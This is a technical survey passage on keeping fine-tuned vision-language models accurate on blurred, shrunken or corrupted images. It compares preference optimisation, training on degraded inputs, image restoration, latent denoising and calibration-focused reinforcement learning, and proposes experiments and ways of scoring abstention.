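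Rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write are another problem. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that these easy negatives still produce sizeable updates when their loss is small. DPO gives such a pair less weight, but only once the gap between the two responses is wide. The updates push probability towards whatever the model already favours, which makes it overconfident. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) similarly objects that drastically altered images are so easy to tell from the originals that the model can take shortcuts.

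The remedy, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's term in the gap by a cooling weight

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where the first term is the response's average log-probability per token, and the floor and τ are settings. As the rejected response becomes improbable, *w* approaches zero and training mainly raises the preferred one. An average can hide a single bad token, though. If a wrong response to the sales table has eight tokens and only the misread digit is improbable, at −8, the average is still −1. With a floor of −3 and τ at 1, the weight would be 0.88, so CW-DPO would treat the response as a hard negative.

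The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on image captions and averaged the results of five runs. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Training | COCO, CIDEr | NoCaps, CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 116.2 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT | 136.5 | 120.4 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 118.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 123.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

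Ordinary DPO did worse than SFT on three of these four measures, so DPO does not always have the advantage that Huang and colleagues found. In a separate test with 10,000 simple examples, DPO raised the calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.25. CW-DPO kept it at 0.08 to 0.10.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the cooling weight. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), identifies the weight as the main source of the gains. In the conference version, holding the weight constant lowered scores by only 1.1 CIDEr points on COCO and 1.0 point on MMMU. Removing the first stage, a form of SFT that discourages overconfidence, lowered them by 5.0 and 2.8 points.

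The earlier version also recommends tracking the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs and using them to decide when to stop training. Many training logs show only the loss and the gap between the two, which isn't enough to detect displacement. Detecting it requires logging each log-probability separately, relative to the reference model.

| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning | What to do |
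|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | Training works as intended | Check accuracy as usual |
| Both fall, rejected faster | Likelihood displacement | Read new responses to see where the probability went |
| Preferred is flat, rejected is already very low and still falling | Easy negatives | Stop earlier or choose more plausible rejected responses |
| Gap grows on training pairs but not on held-out ones | Memorisation | Use fewer passes or more questions |

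A fall in the preferred response's log-probability doesn't prove that accuracy fell, since long responses can lose probability to paraphrases. Only two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets of Qwen response pairs made the model worse, and in both cases the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell. In both datasets, a 72-billion-parameter model had written the preferred responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model had written the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training suppressed rejected responses that were better than those of the model being trained.

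### The missing experiment

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to independently vary the training method, the images shown during training, and the use of a KL penalty towards the untuned model. The training method is SFT, DPO with wrong responses to clean images, or DPO with wrong responses to degraded images. The images shown during training are either always clean or degraded half the time, and the KL penalty is either present or absent, which makes 12 combinations. The source of the wrong response and the input image have to be separate factors because SFT has no rejected responses and can use degraded images only as inputs.

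All 12 should use the same questions and preferred responses. For each question, the experimenter samples perhaps 16 responses to the clean image and 16 to the degraded copy. A question qualifies if the clean image yields a correct response, each image yields a wrong one, and the two wrong responses are within about 10 percent of each other in length. The preferred response should also be of similar length, so that DPO can't succeed by teaching the model to write shorter responses. The degraded images must remain readable, or the model will learn to guess.

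This matching excludes questions that the model never gets wrong on clean images. Only degraded images can yield pairs from those questions, which may be the method's main practical benefit. A second comparison should therefore let each version of DPO collect whatever pairs it can from the same pool of questions.

SFT and DPO also need different learning rates, so each combination should get the same number of tuning trials on clean validation questions. The experimenter should report how far each model drifted from the untuned one, measured by KL divergence on the same prompts, because DPO already has a soft limit on drift and the comparison is fairest when models have drifted equally far.

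| Comparison | Interpretation of a difference |
|---|---|
| SFT against DPO with clean-image errors, at equal drift | Training on wrong answers matters |
| Clean-image errors against degraded-image errors in DPO | The image contrast matters, and adds robustness if its lead is larger on degraded test images |
| Clean against mixed inputs | Practice on degraded images matters |
| With against without the KL penalty | Limiting drift matters |

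Two extra DPO runs would make the results easier to interpret. One would use rejected responses written without an image. The other would use pairs of equally good responses, with the preferred one picked at random, and should have no effect.

Each combination needs about five random seeds, for a total of 60 runs per model and training set. With 2,841 questions per run, one pass per run adds up to about 170,000 training examples, roughly a fifth of the 800,000 pairs that Luo and colleagues used to train LLaVA-1.5. More seeds reduce the noise from training but not the noise from the choice of test questions, so the test sets should be large. The main comparison should also be fixed beforehand.

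The models should be newer than Qwen2.5-VL. In *MMTABREAL* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tables, Qwen3-VL beat Qwen2.5-VL by about 7 to 10 points across answer types when the tables were images. Qwen3.5 is newer than both. Testing a model from another family, such as InternVL, would show whether the result depends on how Qwen models handle small images. Shrinking every image to 10 percent would be harder for some models than for others, so it is better to choose the size at which each untuned model loses a set amount, such as 20 points, and also test milder and stronger shrinking.

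## Other ways to keep a fine-tuned model accurate on degraded images

A simpler method than preference training is to keep fine-tuning on correct answers but degrade the input images. For example, the model might train on the answer "48 minus 31 is 17" with a blurred or shrunken copy of a sales table as input. Other methods restore the image before answering, train the language model to handle damaged image tokens, or use reinforcement learning on clean and corrupted copies of the same image.

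### Degraded images with correct answers

This method adds one step to SFT. After rejection sampling on clean images, the developer replaces some of the images with degraded copies and keeps the responses unchanged. Making the copies takes very little compute, and the finished model runs at its usual speed.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Matters*, tried perturbed training images with SFT, DPO and RL, starting each time from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They sampled 16 responses per question. SFT used the longest correct response, and DPO paired it with the shortest wrong one. Their RL method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question during training, five in this case. If response *i* has reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

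$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. If two of five responses to the sales table are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. If all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Most of the perturbations left the answer legible. The researchers placed an unrelated picture beside the original, blended in 5 to 20 percent of another picture, or rotated the image by up to about 15 degrees. Across five training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, a random mix of these raised the average score by 0.8 points for SFT and GRPO and by 1.2 points for DPO.

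They also tried perturbations that destroy information: very strong noise, very strong blur, and cropping away half the image. The models below were trained on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems. Scores are averages over the four benchmarks, and the untuned model's average was 49.6.

| Training images | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Mix of mild perturbations | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.4 |
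| Strong noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| Half the image cropped away | 50.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Strong blur | 47.4 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

DPO on strongly blurred images left the model 9.2 points below the untuned one, which fits the earlier concern about conditioning on unreadable images. SFT and DPO train on stored responses, which may mention details that the blur has removed, whereas GRPO samples its responses from the blurred image. When the image is illegible, most groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and have no effect on training. But GRPO also had a KL penalty and a learning rate 50 times lower than DPO's, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less.

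All of these tests used ordinary images, so they measure the training's effect on clean accuracy, not robustness. After SFT on unperturbed images from the five training sets, the model scored between 24.8 and 25.9 percent on MathVision, compared with 25.4 percent before. The training questions were mostly about mathematics and science. SFT on a model's own answers therefore does not always cause the large MathVision losses that Huang and colleagues found after training on photographs and tables.

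*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of scores on degraded images. It tests Bagel, a model that can both read and generate images, on six benchmarks with 16 kinds of corruption. Fine-tuning on corrupted images raised Bagel's average score under strong corruption from 59.57 to 62.11. On R-Bench, a separate benchmark of real-world corruptions, the score rose only from 61.64 to 62.42. The paper doesn't report this model's score on clean images, so we can't calculate the degradation-specific change *D*.

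### Side effects on other conditions

The smaller gain on R-Bench suggests that a model may learn to handle only the damage it trained on. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this in an image classifier in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned copies of the classifier on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures. The copy trained on the strongest blur improved from 64.9 percent to 75.3 percent accuracy on new blurred pictures. Training on blur hardly changed accuracy on noisy pictures, or vice versa, and accuracy on clean pictures also stayed about the same. With 1,000 test pictures, a change of one or two points would be hard to detect.

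Tuning a robot-control model for one condition can make it perform worse under others. In *VLA-RETAIN*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned only the visual part of five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They tuned the models on either new camera angles or sensor noise, then compared each tuned model with its original on the same 10,030 simulated tasks. The tasks covered seven kinds of change, including lighting, wording and object layout.

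The average change on the six conditions that a model had not trained for was negative in 8 of 10 cases. Xu and colleagues also ran the models on unperturbed tasks. As in *D*, the last column below gives the average change on the six conditions minus the change on unperturbed tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

| Tuned on | Model | Trained condition | Average elsewhere | Unperturbed tasks | Difference |
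|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | −0.55 | +1.95 |
| Camera angle | π<sub>0.5</sub> | +22.0 | −0.3 | −0.70 | +0.40 |
| Camera angle | InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −0.30 | −4.90 |
| Camera angle | NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | −13.40 | +3.30 |
| Camera angle | X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | −3.80 | −0.80 |
| Sensor noise | OpenVLA-OFT | +19.8 | +0.3 | −0.60 | +0.90 |
| Sensor noise | π<sub>0.5</sub> | +10.2 | −1.3 | −1.30 | 0.00 |
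| Sensor noise | InternVLA-A1.5 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −0.95 | −1.55 |
| Sensor noise | NORA-1.5 | +45.3 | −1.0 | −1.95 | +0.95 |
| Sensor noise | X-VLA | +32.8 | −2.2 | −1.05 | −1.15 |

The average loss elsewhere is about 2.6 points, and almost all of it disappears after the subtraction. Xu and colleagues conclude that general forgetting doesn't fully explain the losses, because nearly every tuned model still does worse on at least one condition after the subtraction. But with six conditions per model, chance alone would usually make at least one result negative. InternVLA-A1.5 is the clearest case of a loss that forgetting can't explain.

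Two cheap measures reduced the side effects. Training on a mixture of perturbations gave all five models a better overall result than training on one, although each still lost ground on some condition. The second measure averages the weights of the untuned and tuned models:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{untuned}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

With α at 0.75, X-VLA's gain on new camera angles shrank from 69.4 to 59.8 points, but its average loss elsewhere fell from 4.6 points to zero. OpenVLA-OFT also kept most of its gain and improved slightly elsewhere. Averaging needs no further training, so anyone with a fine-tuned VLM can try several values of α on clean and degraded validation images.

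A penalty that kept the tuned visual features close to the original ones was less dependable. It helped X-VLA but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by an average of 23.1 points in the conditions it had not trained for. The KL penalty that prevented forgetting in the photograph-rating model acts on the answers instead of the features, and nobody seems to have tested it for this purpose.

### Restoring the image before answering

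A restoration model can sharpen or denoise an image before the VLM processes it. This requires no change to the VLM, but the developer has to run a second model, and a restorer designed to produce natural-looking images may not recover the details needed to answer the question.

CLEAR builds image restoration into the VLM, Bagel. Given a degraded image and a question, Bagel either answers immediately or first runs its own image generator. The generator takes 30 steps to produce an internal representation of a cleaner image, which Bagel then uses along with the degraded image to answer.

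Hao and colleagues trained this behaviour in two stages. The first used about 24,900 corrupted images with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. Each example showed a direct answer if untuned Bagel had answered the question correctly, and restoration first if it hadn't. The second stage used a form of GRPO to train text and image generation together. The reward depended mostly on the final answer, and less on format and the decision to restore. It did not depend on how good the restored image looked.

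| Method | Strong corruption | R-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel, untuned | 59.57 | 61.64 |
| Bagel, same two stages without image generation | 59.56 | 62.82 |
| Bagel, fine-tuned on corrupted images | 62.11 | 62.42 |
| NAFNet restores, Bagel answers | 61.38 | 65.05 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 restores, Bagel answers | 61.91 | 65.05 |
| CLEAR | 64.97 | 67.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 62.38 | 65.05 |
| DiffBIR restores, Qwen2.5-VL answers | 63.29 | 66.26 |

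Training the model to reason about the damage in text alone (second row) gained nothing under strong corruption and about one point on R-Bench. Restoring images with a separate model did better on R-Bench than fine-tuning on corrupted images, but slightly worse on the strong corruptions, which the fine-tuned model had probably seen in training. For Qwen2.5-VL, a separate restorer added only about one point on each test.

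CLEAR's advantage is partly a general improvement. It gained 3.41 points on clean images and 5.40 under strong corruption, so *D* is about +2.0. At low severity, *D* is zero. When Hao and colleagues applied three medium-strength corruptions to each image, a combination the model had not trained on, it gained 2.68 points, less than on clean images.

Their gain for single corruptions of medium strength is much larger, at 8.93 points, but it depends on a strange baseline, in which untuned Bagel scored lower with one medium corruption (59.44) than with three (63.16). Hao and colleagues suggest that moderately distorted images mislead the model more than badly distorted ones, but that doesn't explain why three medium corruptions did less harm than one. A fault in how the untuned model's answers were scored seems at least as likely.

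One control in CLEAR tests whether the restored content matters by replacing the generated representation with that of the degraded image, which gives the model the same number of extra tokens but no new detail. The score under strong corruption fell from 64.97 to 62.06, almost exactly the score from fine-tuning on corrupted images. About half of CLEAR's gain therefore seems to come from restoration and the rest from training.

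The trained model restores an image only when it predicts that restoration is needed, which happens for 5 percent of images at low severity, 12 percent at medium and 36 percent at high. Answering a question takes about 5.2 seconds when the model restores the image.

The main danger of restoring images is that the restorer may invent detail. If a table showing 48 and a table showing 43 shrink to the same pixels, any restorer has to produce the same picture for both, and it may draw a sharp digit that is wrong. A restorer can use general knowledge to fill in a blurred dog's ear, but not a sales figure. Most of the questions in Hao and colleagues' benchmarks concern objects and scenes, so their results may be too optimistic for documents. A fair test for the sales table would count how often restoration turns an ambiguous digit into a clear but wrong one.

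### Training the language model on damaged image tokens

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, damage the image tokens instead of the image. During training, they add random noise to some tokens and replace others with a placeholder. A noised token becomes

$$\tilde z_i = (1-\tau_i)\,z_i + \tau_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the original token, ε<sub>i</sub> is Gaussian noise and τ<sub>i</sub> is a random strength. Tokens from the most prominent parts of the picture tend to receive noise, which leaves some of their content, while less important ones are more likely to be masked completely.

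The model still learns to write the correct text, but it also has a second task. A small decoder takes the vectors from a middle layer of the language model and tries to reproduce what the image encoder computed for the undamaged patches. If ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the target and *C* is the set of damaged tokens, the main extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\left\|\frac{\hat y_i}{\|\hat y_i\|} - \frac{y_i}{\|y_i\|}\right\|^2$$

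Each term equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a prediction with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.2. Other losses keep different patches distinguishable, because a model could otherwise keep this loss fairly low by predicting nearly the same vector for every patch. In the sales table, that would make neighboring cells hard to tell apart.

The developer removes the decoder and the noise after training, so they don't slow the model down when it answers. Parikh and colleagues tested three open models on 18 benchmarks and report that the method was more accurate than strong baselines and lost less accuracy under both moderate and severe image corruption.

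The method trains the language model and its visual vectors together, which may avoid the problem Zhu and colleagues had when they repaired the vectors but left the read-out unchanged. But it adds independent noise to some of the tokens after the encoder has processed a clean image, whereas real blur affects the image before encoding and changes all the tokens in related ways. Shrinking an image also reduces the number of tokens, which this training doesn't reproduce. The method needs access to internal layers and several extra losses, so it best suits developers who already run the full instruction-tuning stage. A user fine-tuning a released model on a few thousand tables would find it much easier to add degraded images to the training data.

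### Reinforcement learning with clean and corrupted images

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the contrast between clean and corrupted images to train a model's confidence. The model answers each question eight times with the clean image and eight times with a corrupted copy, and outputs a confidence from 0 to 1 each time. GRPO rewards correct answers as usual, with two added terms.

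The ranking term compares responses to the same image. It penalises the model unless a right response has a confidence at least 0.05 higher than a wrong one. The corruption term compares the two images. If *c*<sub>clean</sub> and *c*<sub>corr</sub> are the stated confidences and *s* is the severity of the corruption, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; c_{\text{corr}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\big)$$

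Here *m* + α*s* is the required gap, which grows with severity. If the required gap is 0.10 and the model's confidence on the clean sales table is 0.90, a confidence of 0.85 on the corrupted copy adds a penalty of 0.05, and a confidence of 0.80 or lower adds none.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as percentages. A lower calibration error is better.

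| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe corruption | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.0 | 61.8 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| With corruption term | 62.3 | 61.2 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| With ranking term | 66.0 | 64.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| With both | 64.3 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 29.4 |

The corruption term improves calibration almost as much on clean images as on corrupted ones, although it is meant to make confidence depend on image quality. It also slightly lowers accuracy. If the model trained with both terms is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 91 percent on clean images and 92 percent on severely corrupted ones. The model has become less confident in general, but its confidence does not fall as the images get worse.

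The accuracy gain from the ranking term needs checking. In both Qwen models that Cui and colleagues trained, the term raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points and calibration error by 1.0 point at each of three severity levels. Separate measurements rarely agree so closely. The questions are also a weak test of reading, since severe corruption lowered the GRPO model's accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Models trained at a corruption severity of 0.6 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, had poorer calibration and lower accuracy than models trained at 0.2. Increasing the weight of the corruption term from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 63.4 to 58.9 percent. The term also trains the model to be less confident on every corrupted image, even one it can still read, such as a HiTab table at 40 percent size.

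RL can also work without an answer key. In *SSL4RL*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reward a model for solving puzzles made from the image itself, such as working out how far it has been rotated. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images from MMBench, which was also the main test benchmark. With the rotation puzzle, its score rose from 72.99 to 80.38 on the original images and from 66.80 to 72.11 on mildly perturbed ones. The gain on perturbed images is large, but it is 2.1 points smaller than the gain on the originals (*D* = −2.1), so the training did not make the model specifically more robust. The 7B model gained less than 1.5 points.

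In another of their puzzles, the model must decide whether two altered images come from the same original. The alterations included blur, greyscale and colour changes, much like those in the perturbed test. The model trained on this puzzle lost 3.7 points on clean images and 6.9 on perturbed ones. Training on damaged images is evidently not enough to keep a model accurate on them when the task doesn't require it to read them.

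### Misleading text

Models tuned with RL can still rely too much on text. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL. When they put a false caption before each question, such as one that placed an object on the wrong side, accuracy dropped substantially. Adding the disclaimer "but I could be wrong" restored some of the accuracy.

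Training on both true and false captions brought the model's accuracy with false captions close to its normal level. This training helped much less when the false statement came at the start of the model's own reasoning.

These tests used undegraded images, but the weakness should matter more on degraded ones. Someone might upload the shrunken sales table and add, "I think the North sold 43." If the model can't read the number in the image, that sentence is its only evidence. A test for document software should therefore pair images of several qualities with wrong text from a user or a text-recognition program.

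### When the model should say that it cannot read the image

When a model admits that a figure is illegible, the user can look for a better scan. Whether a model should answer from a partly readable image depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an admission is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected value of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), so the model should answer only if

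$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong figure in the accounts does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (λ = 9), the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. For a casual question about a holiday photograph, λ may be close to zero, so the model can guess even when it is unsure.

Ordinary accuracy sets λ to zero, so an admission never scores better than a guess. On HiTab tables shrunk to 10 percent, a model that gave only the untuned 7B model's correct answers and called everything else illegible would get the same score, 33.4 percent, though it would be far more useful. A more careful model can even look worse:

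| Result on 100 degraded tables | Model that always answers | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong | 60 | 4 |
| "Illegible" | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 40% | 90% |
| Score with λ = 1 | −20 | +32 |

The same problem affects training. Suppose GRPO samples five responses to a question about an unreadable table: one lucky guess, two wrong numbers and two admissions that the table can't be read. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, the guess has an advantage of +2 and the other four have −0.5, so training discourages an admission as strongly as a wrong number. If wrong answers instead get −1 and admissions still get 0, the advantages are about +1.6 for the guess, −1.1 for the wrong numbers and +0.3 for the admissions. The lucky guess still does best, so training needs many samples per question to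 show that guessing usually fails.

Adding an "I'm not sure" option at test time is not enough. When Zhao and colleagues added one to ordinary multiple-choice questions, the five models chose it on average for 0.6 to 8.1 percent of questions. The pictures were readable, so low rates on the ordinary questions are reasonable. But the rates did not clearly increase when the captions were false, and Vision-R1's rate fell, which suggests that the models did not detect the misleading captions.

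To teach a model to say when a figure is illegible, a developer can degrade each training image to several levels and sample perhaps 16 responses at each level. If none is right, the developer changes the target response to say that the figure is illegible. If at least a few are right, the correct answer stays as the target. A person should check some of the images near the boundary, since a model can fail on a table that people read easily, and training it to call that table illegible would make the failure permanent. For yes-or-no questions, human labels are safer.

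The test set then needs both readable and unreadable images. The tester counts how often the model says it can't read a readable image and how often it invents an answer for an unreadable one. A single accuracy score would combine these two errors and could improve even while the model invents more answers.

### Which option suits which deployment

The table matches each method to a use based on the resources it requires and how it is likely to fail. It doesn't rank the methods by score because these studies used different models and benchmarks.

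| Deployment | Option to try first | Cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known degradation that leaves images readable, such as faxes | SFT on a mix of clean and degraded images | Very little | Accuracy on clean images and on other degradations |
| Many unpredictable degradations | SFT on a mixture of degradations, then averaging with the untuned weights | Extra test runs | The worst condition as well as the average |
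| Mostly clean images, with an answer key | Preference pairs with clean images as input | DPO training | Log-probabilities and response lengths |
| Scenes and objects, where a delay of several seconds is acceptable | Restoration, with the original image kept as input | A second model, or training like CLEAR's | Invented details |
| A new VLM that has to answer quickly | Latent denoising | Extra losses and access to internal layers | Real blur and low resolution, not only noisy tokens |
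| A small model and no labels | RL on puzzles made from the images | RL training | Whether degraded images gain as much as clean ones |
| Several candidate answers, ranked by confidence | Ranking-aware calibration | RL on pairs of images | Whether confidence falls when images become unreadable |
| Accounts, medical forms and other uses where mistakes are expensive | Training to admit illegibility, with a person or a new scan as backup | Labels for which images are readable | Invented answers and unnecessary admissions, counted separately |
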